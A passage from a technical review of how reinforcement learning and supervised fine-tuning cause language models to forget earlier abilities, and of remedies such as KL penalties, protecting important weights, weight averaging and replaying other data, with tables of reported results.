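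Even within a task, the divergence mainly distinguishes GRPO from the two kinds of SFT. Of the two SFT versions, the one with the larger divergence forgot more in only two of the six rows, so the divergence would have been little help to a developer choosing between SFT datasets.

The theory has more difficulty explaining why Self-SFT on MMLU lowered the Llama model's scores on other tasks by 34.6 points. With enough samples, the starting model's own correct responses are exactly the ideal training examples, because they appear in the same proportions as the model originally produced them. A likely reason for the drop is that Chen and colleagues sampled only five responses per prompt and trained on the correct ones twice, at a fairly high learning rate, so the model could memorise those responses instead of keeping its original range of responses. This was less of a danger in the digit task,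 which had only ten possible labels.

Better settings greatly reduce forgetting in SFT. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) repeats some of these comparisons three times each and then retunes SFT. For the 1B model trained on MMLU, retuning cut SFT's loss on other tests from 24.0 points to 2.7 and raised its gain from 4.3 to 6.2. GRPO still did better, with a gain of 8.7 and a loss of 0.1. In the IFEval comparison, retuning cut SFT's loss from 20.8 to 3.9, while GRPO lost 0.3. SFT still gained more there, 24.6 points against GRPO's 21.6. After retuning, GRPO still forgot less than SFT in these runs, but by a few points instead of more than 20.

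### Why does reinforcement learning forget less?

Both groups think RL forgets less because it learns from on-policy data. Each update then adjusts behaviour the model already has, whereas SFT can pull the model towards responses it would almost never write. Shenfeld and colleagues report that Lai and colleagues instead credit negative examples, the wrong answers that GRPO makes less likely.

To compare these explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry task with four methods:

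| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's current responses** | REINFORCE | GRPO |
| **Responses from other models** | SFT | SimPO |

REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm used here with a reward of 1 or 0, retained about as much as GRPO. SimPO, a form of preference training, forgot about as much as SFT. Negative examples were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for limiting forgetting, at least on this task.

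Chen and colleagues also found little forgetting with REINFORCE, although some of those runs hardly learned anything. On Countdown, REINFORCE raised the Llama model's score by 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO, so its low forgetting there is weak evidence. The comparison is fairer for the Qwen 7B model, where REINFORCE gained 11.9 points on Countdown and lost nothing on average on other tasks, while SFT gained 10.4 and lost 29.2 on other tasks.

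An explicit KL penalty isn't the main reason either. *RL's Razor* used none and argues that reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model without one, although Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, describe it as partly crediting such a penalty. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with and without a KL penalty and got similar results, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval.

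A fourth explanation is that SFT changes the weights more. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found much larger weight changes from SFT in every layer, and suggested that reinforcement learning might forget more if it made the larger updates. Weight change predicted forgetting poorly in the digit experiment, which counts against this as a full explanation. But the gains from retuning SFT show that training settings matter as well as the source of the data.

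Some of these explanations are compatible because they describe different steps in one process. On-policy data and gentle settings could both keep a model's responses close to the original, which could leave its internal workings intact. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's circuits (groups of components that work together on a task) than SFT did, but it learned the new task more slowly. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represent random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and SFT scored 0.56. Neither result explains why a larger change in responses to new prompts should damage old abilities, a question that *RL's Razor* leaves open.

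In practice, training on a model's own responses can reduce forgetting even if its current version didn't write them. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new examples at the start of each pass through the data, SFT matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Khan and colleagues trained mostly on responses from successive checkpoints of an earlier SFT run. Their 1.5B Qwen model scored 65.4% on ARC-Challenge afterwards, compared with 66.9% before training, 66.7% after GRPO and 42.3% after ordinary SFT.

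### When reinforcement learning does forget

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies made reinforcement learning look safer than it is. They mainly criticize work on models that handle images. One study tested a model on datasets two to seven years older than the model, so it may have seen similar material in its original training, which would make those skills easier to keep. Another drew its conclusions from a single jigsaw task.

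They therefore chose five visual reasoning tasks from datasets released between May and October 2025: medical images, route finding, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. The tasks had to leave plenty of room for improvement, and they also checked that the model gave the correct answers fairly low probability before training. They then trained Qwen3-VL models on the tasks one after another. The table shows results for the 4B model. The reinforcement learning columns show GSPO, a relative of GRPO. GSPO had the best final average of the standard algorithms without a KL penalty.

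| Task, in training order | Before training | RL: after this task | RL: after all five | SFT: after this task | SFT: after all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | 48.73% | 69.27% | 58.40% | 74.19% | 52.12% |
| Route finding | 20.77% | 85.85% | 43.20% | 72.79% | 5.70% |
| Geometry | 39.06% | 61.49% | 48.82% | 46.80% | 37.37% |
| Puzzles | 24.75% | 87.75% | 83.25% | 85.50% | 71.75% |
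| Financial charts | 38.95% | 46.00% | 46.00% | 34.55% | 34.55% |

The scores before training come from the prompt used for reinforcement learning, which asks the model to reason before answering. Scores on the first four tasks fell from the level they had reached by an average of 17.7 points under reinforcement learning and 28.1 points under SFT. The route-finding score fell by 42.7 points under reinforcement learning, which is far too much to be chance.

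The GSPO model mostly lost skill it had only just gained, and it still ended above its original score on every task. With GRPO, however, the route-finding score rose from 20.77% to 46.14%, and then later reinforcement learning lowered it to 15.26%, below where it started.

The model also lost abilities it had before any of this training. Its average on a set of general image benchmarks fell from 59.50% to 53.09% with GRPO, 50.90% with GSPO and 44.89% with SFT. With GRPO, some individual scores changed more than the average, in both directions. Accuracy on questions about real-world photographs fell from 68.24% to 47.58%, while accuracy on MathVista, a test of maths with pictures, rose from 56.90% to 65.10%.

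The comparison with SFT is less certain than these losses. Luo and colleagues trained the SFT models to answer directly, without reasoning traces, whereas the reinforcement learning models reasoned before answering. The SFT models may therefore have forgotten more partly because their training taught them to stop reasoning. This difference doesn't affect the losses measured in the reinforcement learning models.

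### Reconciling the results

Reinforcement learning forgot less than SFT in all of the studies, so they agree more than their titles suggest. How much it forgot seems to depend on how much the model had to change. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct could already solve many maths problems, so GRPO mostly had to make its existing correct solutions more common. The route-finding task required a larger change because the starting model succeeded only about a fifth of the time. Four more rounds of training on other tasks came before or after it, adding up to 2,100 steps.

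A simulation in *Retaining by Doing* shows the same dependence on distance. Chen and colleagues represented a model as a curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. A version of reinforcement learning moved the new hump into place and left the old one almost untouched, while a version of SFT took probability from the old hump to cover the gap. But when the new hump had to move further, reinforcement learning began to damage the old one too. When the curve had only one hump, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT. Sullivan and Koller's experiments on reasoning traces are consistent with this, since traces became harder to follow in the models that had to learn new behaviour.

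The age of the retention tests matters less for instruction following than for the skills in *RL Forgets!*. An instruct model has practised following instructions throughout its earlier training, and users want to know whether that ability survives. A skill learned recently in 600 steps may be much more fragile. Tests like IFEval are old enough to resemble the training data, but many user requests resemble it too.

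Averaging is a bigger problem because it can hide a large drop on one test. If a model's IFEval score fell by 12 points and its scores on the other five retention tests in *RL's Razor* stayed the same, the average would fall by only 2 points. Neither *RL's Razor* nor *Retaining by Doing* reports IFEval scores separately for its runs on maths or puzzles, so instruction following could have worsened substantially despite the small average losses.

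*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports IFEval scores separately and uses the same starting model as *RL's Razor*, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model scored 59.89% before training, 60.81% after GRPO on GSM8K problems, and 59.15% after GRPO on another set of maths problems, BigMath-Easy. Out of 541 prompts, those changes amount to a gain of about five and a loss of about four. Together with the small change after GRPO on customer-service tasks, these results are good evidence that a modest amount of reinforcement learning on a familiar task leaves an instruct model's general instruction following intact.

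Reinforcement learning that preserves general ability in one run may not do so in another. In *Retaining by Doing*, an 8B Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate rose by 1.5 points after GRPO on constraints, but Pyatkin and colleagues saw an 8B Tülu model lose 12 points on AlpacaEval 2 after similar training. In the MathIF experiments, GRPO on maths did less damage than SFT to a 7B base model, but the model probably still lost some compliance. The long sequence of tasks in *RL Forgets!* would have been a harder test of instruction following than any of these runs, but its general benchmarks measure visual reasoning, chart reading and object counting, not compliance with instructions such as word limits.

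## Do limits on change protect other abilities?

Developers can limit how much training changes a model by penalising changes in its responses or weights, or by averaging the old and new weights after training. These limits can reduce the loss of other abilities, but they can also make the model learn less. A limit is worth using only if the model keeps more of its other abilities than it would after a shorter run, without the limit, that reached the same score on the target task. Few experiments on these methods measured instruction following.

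### The KL penalty

The most common limit subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. For each prompt $x$, training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

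where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula into the objective turns it into $\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimum is the exponential update from earlier with a strength of $1/\beta$, so a smaller penalty allows a larger change.

The earlier maths example, in which garbled answers were right more often than clean ones, shows what $\beta$ trades off:

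| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Correct answers | Clean text | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52% | 90% | 0 |
| 1 | 74.7% | 88.4% | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 99.4% | 86.6% | 0.62 |
| 0.04 | Nearly 100% | 86.5% | 0.65 |

A stronger penalty preserves more clean text here, but only by reducing the number of correct answers. The penalty helps more against random drift. At the optimum, two responses with the same reward keep their original probability ratio, so if chance makes garbled answers more common, the penalty makes them less likely again.

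The effect also depends on how $\beta$ compares with the differences in reward. At the optimum with $\beta$ at 0.04, a response that earns 1 point more than another has its relative probability multiplied by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. An advantage of 0.01 points multiplies it by only 1.28. A $\beta$ of this size can hold back a weak incentive, such as the small length penalty in the grammar experiment, but it hardly limits the effect of the reward for a correct answer. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so developers have to find a suitable $\beta$ by experiment.

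In RLHF, the penalty can also keep a model from collapsing. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried different penalty strengths with PPO, the classical RLHF algorithm. Between 0.3 and 0.05, a weaker penalty led to a higher final reward. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its highest possible reward. It suddenly refused to answer prompts or wrote incomplete sentences, and its responses became shorter on average. This pattern appeared across more than 20 runs.

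DPO has the same limit built in, because its loss comes from rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ to solve for the reward. Lin and colleagues mostly set $\beta$ to 0.1 for DPO.

Two recent relatives of GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, drop the penalty so that models can learn more, according to Luo and colleagues. Dropping it also saves computation, because the penalty requires the starting model's probability for every token of every response. The penalty in GRPO was mainly meant to prevent over-optimisation, which is less of a danger when a program checks the answers than when a learned reward model scores them.

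Chen and colleagues mostly found that the penalty made little difference to forgetting. Luo and colleagues compared GRPO without a penalty to GRPO with $\beta$ = 0.04 on their sequence of five visual tasks. The last row, calculated from their results, shows how far scores on the first four tasks fell from the levels the model had reached.

| | 2B, no penalty | 2B, penalty | 4B, no penalty | 4B, penalty |
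|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average just after training on each task** | 55.90% | 48.82% | 59.34% | 58.67% |
| **Average after all five tasks** | 44.29% | 42.32% | 48.46% | 52.15% |
| **Average fall on the first four tasks** | 14.5 points | 8.1 points | 13.6 points | 8.2 points |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention, but both models lost less of what they had learned when trained with it. The 2B model lost less partly because it had learned less. It reached only 25.9% on route finding with the penalty, compared with 54.8% without it, and ended with a lower average. The 4B model learned almost as much with the penalty as without it and finished 3.7 points higher. That looks more like real protection, though a single comparison could be chance.

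### A penalty on the wrong prompts

The penalty's main weakness is that it covers only the training prompts. If these are all maths problems, the model's emails could double in length with almost no penalty, as long as its maths solutions barely change. Luo and colleagues argue that limiting change on the current task can prevent forgetting only if the old and new tasks are similar enough.

This is compatible with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. A measure can predict forgetting in ordinary training runs but become less informative once a penalty limits it, because the penalty restrains the measured change without necessarily restraining other changes.

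GRPO's penalty also measures divergence in a direction that only weakly discourages the model from abandoning a behaviour. Suppose the starting model writes short emails half the time, and the trained model does so 0.1% of the time. The divergence GRPO uses, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, is 0.69 and would hardly rise if short emails disappeared altogether. The reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, is already 2.76 and would grow without limit as the share of short emails approached zero. So even if a developer added emails to the training prompts, GRPO's penalty would be a fairly weak defence against losing a behaviour completely.

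### How little change would guarantee retention?

Luo and colleagues prove a bound that uses the old task's prompts and the reverse direction:

$$|\eta(\pi_0)-\eta(\pi)|\le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before the new training, $\eta$ is a model's average score on the old task, $B$ is the highest possible score minus the lowest, and $H$ is the maximum response length in tokens. $\bar D$ is the mean divergence per token, measured on $\pi_0$'s responses to the old task's prompts.

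The proof has three main steps. First, the average score can change by at most $B$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any set of responses. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Third, the KL divergence over a whole response is $H$ times the mean divergence per token.

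The old task can be instruction following. If a response scores 1 for meeting every constraint and 0 otherwise, then $B$ is 1 and the bound limits the fall in hard accuracy. Suppose responses can be up to 500 tokens long and a developer wants to guarantee a fall of less than 5 percentage points. Setting $0.05=\sqrt{250\,\bar D}$ gives

$$\bar D=\frac{0.05^2}{250}=0.00001,$$

so the divergence must stay below 0.00001 nats per token (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the old model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step, their probabilities could move only from 50% to about 50.2%. At 0.004 nats per token, the bound reaches 1 and rules out nothing.

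The guarantee is this demanding because it covers the worst case, in which every change in the text affects whether the response passes. But many changes are harmless. For example, a model that starts opening its emails with "Hello" instead of "Hi" may have a high divergence and still keep to word limits as before. The bound is therefore more useful for deciding where to measure change than for setting a safe limit.

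A developer with prompts from the old task could also just measure the model's score on them, but the divergence gives a training signal at every token, so a penalty can use it directly. Luo and colleagues point out that old data are often unavailable because of privacy or the cost of using them. This matters less for instruction following, since requests with word limits are easy to write and the starting model can supply the responses.

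### Protecting important weights

Another approach needs no old data during the new training, because it limits changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the weights before the new training. The divergence on the old task is zero there and can't be lower, so its slope is also zero, and for small changes it grows roughly with the square of the movement. Ignoring interactions between weights,

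$$\bar D\approx\frac12\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k)^2,$$

where $F_k$ is the Fisher information of weight $k$, the average squared derivative of a token's log probability with respect to that weight. It is large when a small change in the weight has a strong effect on the output.

Elastic weight consolidation, which Luo and colleagues trace to a 2017 paper by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, uses this kind of information to penalize changes to the weights. If one weight has a Fisher value of 100 and another has a value of 1, moving the first by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the penalty, while moving the second by the same amount adds 0.005. If changing either weight would improve the new task equally, training will mostly change the second.

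Estimating these values requires extra gradient computations and a stored number for every weight, which is expensive for a large model. Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that Luo and colleagues propose, instead assumes that the weights that moved most while the model was learning a task are the important ones for that task. It works as follows:

1. Train on the first task with GSPO and no penalty.
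2. Compare the weights before and after. In each block of weights, add the ones that moved most to a protected set. Luo and colleagues added the top 2.5% in their 4B and 8B models and the top 10% in the 2B model.
3. Train on the next task with a penalty on any movement of the protected weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each further task. The protected set grows each time, so by the fifth task it can cover up to 10% of the weights in the 4B model.

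If $S$ is the protected set, the loss in step 3 is

$$L=L_{\mathrm{RL}}+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}|\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k|,$$

with $\lambda$ set to 100. The table compares CPO with plain GSPO on the five visual tasks and on general image benchmarks that were not part of the training.

| | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Just after each task, GSPO** | 64.70% | 70.07% | 69.36% |
| **Just after each task, CPO** | 65.34% | 69.73% | 69.23% |
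| **After all five tasks, GSPO** | 49.89% | 55.93% | 55.56% |
| **After all five tasks, CPO** | 53.82% | 67.32% | 67.48% |
| **General benchmarks, before training** | 50.13% | 59.50% | 59.71% |
| **General benchmarks, GSPO** | 46.18% | 50.90% | 53.72% |
| **General benchmarks, CPO** | 50.01% | 64.30% | 65.03% |

The models trained with CPO learned about as much as the others and forgot less, so this limit did more than slow the training down. With CPO, the 4B model's route-finding score fell about 10 points, from 83.6% to 73.7%, compared with almost 43 points under GSPO. CPO protected the 2B model less, with a final route-finding score of 23.7%, compared with 20.6% under GSPO.

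The averages on the general benchmarks hide several large losses. CPO left the 2B model's average almost unchanged, but accuracy fell from 83.30% to 65.38% on counting objects and from 60.98% to 46.06% on one set of questions about charts. The 4B model's accuracy on questions about real-world photographs fell from 68.24% to 59.87% with GSPO and to 49.41% with CPO. Gains on other benchmarks outweighed this loss with CPO, including a rise from 56.90% to 73.90% on MathVista.

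Luo and colleagues also tested variations of the method on the 4B model. Protecting randomly chosen weights gave a final average of 56.15%, almost the same as GSPO, so the choice of weights matters. Penalising the square of each weight's movement instead of its absolute value gave 57.36%. The squared penalty barely resists very small movements, and many protected weights drifted a little. The absolute penalty resists small movements as strongly as large ones, so most protected weights stayed close to their old values.

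This experiment supports the choice of weights better than the theory does. The proof that movement indicates importance assumes plain gradient steps, but Luo and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales gradients. Under AdamW, a weight with small but consistent gradients can move as far as one with large gradients.

CPO would not help in the most common case of narrow training, where a developer trains an instruct model on maths in a single run. The protected set is empty during the first task, so there is no penalty. The developer could treat instruction tuning as the first task, by comparing the model before and after instruction tuning and protecting the weights that changed most. Luo and colleagues didn't try this, and their benchmarks don't test instruction following.

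### Preserving relationships between representations

A limit can also apply to a model's hidden representations, the lists of numbers that stand for each token inside the model. Tian and Long (2026), in *Mitigating Capability Degradation in LLM Self-Improvement via Representation Geometry Regularization*, test this with on-policy self-distillation. Here, a model writes a response, and a second copy, given extra information such as a verified solution, assigns probabilities to the same tokens. The first copy learns to match these probabilities. Tian and Long noticed that models trained this way began to fail some problems they had solved earlier in the run, even while their overall accuracy rose.

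Their method, Representation Geometry Regularization (RGR), adds a penalty based on

$$\big\|HH^\top-H_{\mathrm{ref}}H_{\mathrm{ref}}^\top\big\|_F^2,$$

where each row of $H$ is the representation of one token in the response and $H_{\mathrm{ref}}$ holds the frozen copy's representations. The entries of $HH^\top$ are the dot products between every pair of tokens, and the penalty adds up the squared changes in them. Suppose a response has two tokens with representations (1, 0) and (0, 1). If training rotates both by the same angle, their dot products don't change and the penalty is zero. If it moves only the second, to (0.6, 0.8), the dot product between the two rises from 0 to 0.6. That entry appears twice in the matrix, so the penalty is 2 × 0.36 = 0.72. A second term applies a similar penalty to $H^\top H$, to control how spread out the model's output probabilities are.

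To test forgetting, Tian and Long trained a model on maths with each of four self-distillation methods, then on tool use. They compared its AIME 2024 scores before and after the tool-use training.

| Method | Points lost without RGR | Points lost with RGR |
|---|---|---|
| OPSD | 1.95 | 1.83 |
| SDPO | 5.28 | 1.94 |
| SRPO | 3.06 | 1.11 |
| RLSD | 3.05 | 3.39 |

RGR reduced forgetting with three methods and slightly increased it with RLSD. RLSD is the closest of the four to RLVR, because an automatic check decides the direction of each update and self-distillation affects only its size. The test is too small to show whether RGR would do little for RLVR, as the RLSD result might suggest. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and the models answered each one 12 times, so the increase in forgetting with RLSD amounts to about one response in 360. Even the largest improvement, with SDPO, amounts to about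 12 responses and may well be chance. AIME was also the only retention test, so the results don't show whether RGR protects instruction following or readability.

### Averaging old and new weights

Weight averaging leaves the training run alone and changes the model afterwards. If $w_{\text{old}}$ are the weights before training and $w_{\text{new}}$ the weights after it, the final model uses

$$w=a\,w_{\text{new}}+(1-a)\,w_{\text{old}}.$$

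For example, a weight that moved from 0.30 to 0.50 becomes 0.34 when $a$ is 0.2. A developer can test many values of $a$ after a single training run, whereas each value of $\beta$ needs a new run.

A simple model shows why averaging the old and new weights could keep a larger share of the gain than of the damage. Suppose the old weights are best for the old abilities, the new weights are best for the target task, and performance on each falls with the square of the distance from its best weights. Moving a fraction $a$ of the way from the old weights to the new ones then keeps $1-(1-a)^2$ of the gain on the target task and $a^2$ of the damage to other abilities. At the halfway point, the averaged model has 75% of the gain and 25% of the damage. At $a=0.2$, the figures are 36% and 4%. Real networks may behave differently, and the averaged weights could be worse than both originals.

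In 2023, Lin and colleagues provided early evidence for the method in language models while studying the "alignment tax", the abilities a model loses during RLHF. They taught OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions, then trained it to be helpful and harmless. In each round, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts. The researchers used a reward model to pick the best response to each prompt, then fine-tuned the model on those responses.

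As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at French-to-English translation and reading comprehension. Its score on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. These losses are measured against the model that could already follow instructions, so they came from the preference stage.

The researchers then compared several remedies:

- stopping the training early
- penalising changes in the weights
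- training with LoRA, which restricts the updates to a small number of directions
- penalising changes in the model's output probabilities
- averaging weights during training
- averaging the old and new weights afterwards.

All the methods reduced the losses but also lowered the reward. Averaging after training gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others, including early stopping, so it did more than undo some of the learning. In separate PPO runs, Lin and colleagues compared averaging with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger penalties reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging reduced it much more at the same reward.

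The best ratio also differed between layers. Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three parts and averaged one part at a time, leaving the other two as they were after RLHF. Averaging the first eight layers improved both the reward and the other abilities. They suggest that early layers hold basic features that every task can use, such as representations of words, so combining two versions of these layers gives each task more varied features.

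They used this result to develop heterogeneous model averaging, which gives each part of the model its own ratio. The average of the three ratios stays fixed, and a short optimisation chooses the values that make high-reward responses from the RLHF model most likely. Using six or nine parts instead of three worked slightly worse, probably because the extra ratios overfitted. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, the method raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 8.10% to 9.32%, the reading score from 37.47 to 38.93 and the translation score from 36.55 to 37.23. These gains are small, and the change in win rate could be due to chance.

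Lin and colleagues recommend a ratio of 0.2, which in their formula means 20% new weights and 80% old ones. They say this reduces the alignment tax without lowering the reward. A fifth of the change seems unlikely to keep the whole gain in reward, so developers should try several values on their own model before relying on this one.

### Does averaging work on current models?

Later work only partly supports averaging. Harmon and colleagues counted the questions that models got right before training but wrong after it, and concluded that merging models "does not reliably mitigate forgetting". Their study covers much newer models than OpenLLaMA-3B and a wider range of training, including SFT and reinforcement learning for reasoning.

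*The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) reports more encouraging results from merging Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, with general-purpose ones. The merged models were more accurate than the original reasoning models and used fewer tokens when the reasoning model's share was 0.8 for the 4B model and 0.7 for the 30B model. The choice of share mattered more than the choice of merging algorithm. Averaging can therefore work on recent models even when their weights are far apart, although accuracy and length on reasoning problems don't show whether a model follows a user's constraints.

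The choice of old model matters especially for instruction following. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged the base and instruct versions of Gemma-3 12B to make the model's confidence better match its accuracy. It used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

| Share of instruct model | IFEval | Hard maths problems | General reasoning (BBH) |
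|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 19.41% | 16.31% | 54.31% |
| 0.1 | 20.89% | 23.79% | 55.89% |
| 0.3 | 35.49% | 32.40% | 60.06% |
| 0.5 | 47.50% | 42.98% | 61.74% |
| 1 (instruct model) | 77.08% | 55.82% | 63.27% |

The even mix kept 83% of the instruct model's advantage in general reasoning and 67% in maths, but only 49% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The simple model of averaging predicts 75%. A developer who wants to undo the side effects of a maths run should therefore average with the instruct model that the run started from, because averaging with the base model would weaken instruction following.

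Averaging two specialised models has also had mixed results. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports gains on some tests and a modest loss on another, and describes this kind of merging as a way to balance abilities.

To settle whether averaging protects instruction following from RLVR, researchers could train an instruct model on maths, average its weights with those of the starting model at several ratios, and measure maths accuracy, IFEval and MathIF for each ratio. They would compare the results with earlier checkpoints from the same run and with runs that used different KL penalties. Averaging would be worth using if the averaged models followed more instructions than the others at the same maths accuracy.

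## Does mixing other data into training protect other abilities?

Developers can mix other data into training to give a model practice at the abilities they want to keep, which limits on how much the model changes don't provide. In experiments so far, this has mostly preserved the abilities that the added data covers, and it has sometimes helped with the target task too. But it can slow learning, and abilities that the added data doesn't cover can still get worse.

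### Adding ordinary text to RLHF

OpenAI ran into this problem while building InstructGPT, an early assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3, a base model, on example answers and then used PPO with a learned reward. People much preferred the new models' answers, but the models scored lower than GPT-3 on several public language tests.

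Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds ordinary text to the reinforcement learning. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\ln\pi(u)\big],$$

where $u$ is a passage drawn at random from GPT-3's original training data. The first part is the usual reward with a KL penalty, and $\beta$ was 0.02. The second part is the objective that GPT-3 was first trained on, predicting ordinary text, with a weight $\gamma$ of 27.8.

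The table shows scores for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompts included worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

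The added text restored all of the performance lost on SQuAD and about three-quarters of the performance lost on DROP and translation. It hardly changed how people rated the answers.

Mixing in pretraining data (PPO-ptx) worked less well on DROP when the prompts had no examples. GPT-3 scored 27.53, PPO 13.08 and PPO-ptx 15.23. Much of that loss probably came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), since a separate model trained only by SFT scored 15.79.

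Ouyang and colleagues also tried replacing the added text with a larger KL penalty on their 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even with $\beta$ at 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, the SQuAD and DROP scores didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. PPO-ptx restored both scores with a $\gamma$ of 20 or more. The penalty probably worked less well because it applies only to responses to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers, while the added text covers a much wider range of language.

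PPO-ptx doubled the training time because OpenAI used eight passages of ordinary text for every response in the reinforcement learning. With only four, the model often got worse at predicting ordinary text as training went on. The protection also weakened when the researchers trained the small model for twice as long. Its scores on SQuAD and DROP began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

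The added text also brought back some of GPT-3's faults. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the small GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 19.3% of the time. PPO raised this to 52.4%, but PPO-ptx reached only 28.5%. The largest model lost much less, scoring 75.2% with PPO and 68.9% with PPO-ptx. Web text contains many misconceptions, so training on more of it may have revived them.

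InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions, and it got worse at language tests. In a narrow maths run, instruction following is the ability at risk. InstructGPT therefore shows that mixing in other data can work better than a penalty, but not that it would protect instruction following.

### Choosing how much each goal counts

Replay can also use tasks with their own rewards or example answers, and developers then have to decide how much each task should count. RECAP, a method first posted by Phan and colleagues in October 2025, is designed to adjust these task weights automatically during training.

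For each goal $k$, RECAP compares the average loss in the latest window of training steps, $\mu_k$, with the average in the window before it, $\tilde\mu_k$. It also measures how much the loss varied over both windows, $\sigma_k$. From these it computes

$$c_k=\frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k},\qquad i_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde\mu_k},\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{K\,e^{(c_k+i_k)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{(c_j+i_j)/T}}.$$

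The first number, $c_k$, is above 1 if the loss has recently fallen, and $i_k$ is high if the loss is unstable. Their sum is the goal's priority, and $\lambda_k$ is that goal's weight among the $K$ goals. A lower temperature $T$ makes the weights differ more.

With two goals whose priorities are 1.0 and 1.5, and $T$ at its default of 5, the weights are

$$\frac{2e^{0.2}}{e^{0.2}+e^{0.3}}\approx 0.95\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2e^{0.3}}{e^{0.2}+e^{0.3}}\approx 1.05.$$

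That shift is mild, and the shifts in practice were probably milder. In one run, the reward for correct formatting levelled off after about 50 steps, which gives a priority near 1.0. The reward for correct answers kept fluctuating, with an $i_k$ of about 0.3. If those were the only two goals and both had stopped improving, the weights would be 0.97 for formatting and 1.03 for correct answers.

RECAP is meant to prevent forgetting, but its formula can give slightly less weight to an ability that is getting worse. If the loss on a replayed task doubles from one window to the next, the task's $c_k$ falls to 0.5 and its $i_k$ rises to about 0.24. Its priority is then 0.74, compared with 1.0 for a task whose loss hasn't changed. Phan and colleagues say the method favours goals that are slow to converge, but $c_k$ is higher for goals that are improving quickly.

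The researchers tested RECAP on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images. The target task was solving 70,000 visual reasoning problems, and the replayed data included exercises in locating objects and reading text in pictures. In the table, "equal weights" means drawing equally from each source and never adjusting the weights. "Smaller replay set" means replaying half as much general data as reasoning data. The last column averages all nine tests.

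| Training | Outlining objects (LISA) | Reading text (OCRBench v2) | Maths with diagrams (MathVerse) | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.13 | 39.49 | 26.29 | 46.4 |
| Reasoning only | 57.58 | 38.55 | 40.74 | 52.9 |
| Equal weights | 65.18 | 38.06 | 36.07 | 51.6 |
| Smaller replay set | 64.82 | 35.49 | 37.58 | 53.5 |
| RECAP | 67.24 | 39.72 | 40.83 | 54.7 |

Training on reasoning alone lowered two of the nine scores, and only the fall on LISA was large. Replay prevented that fall in every version. With equal weights, however, the model improved less at maths, and its overall average was lower than after training on reasoning alone.

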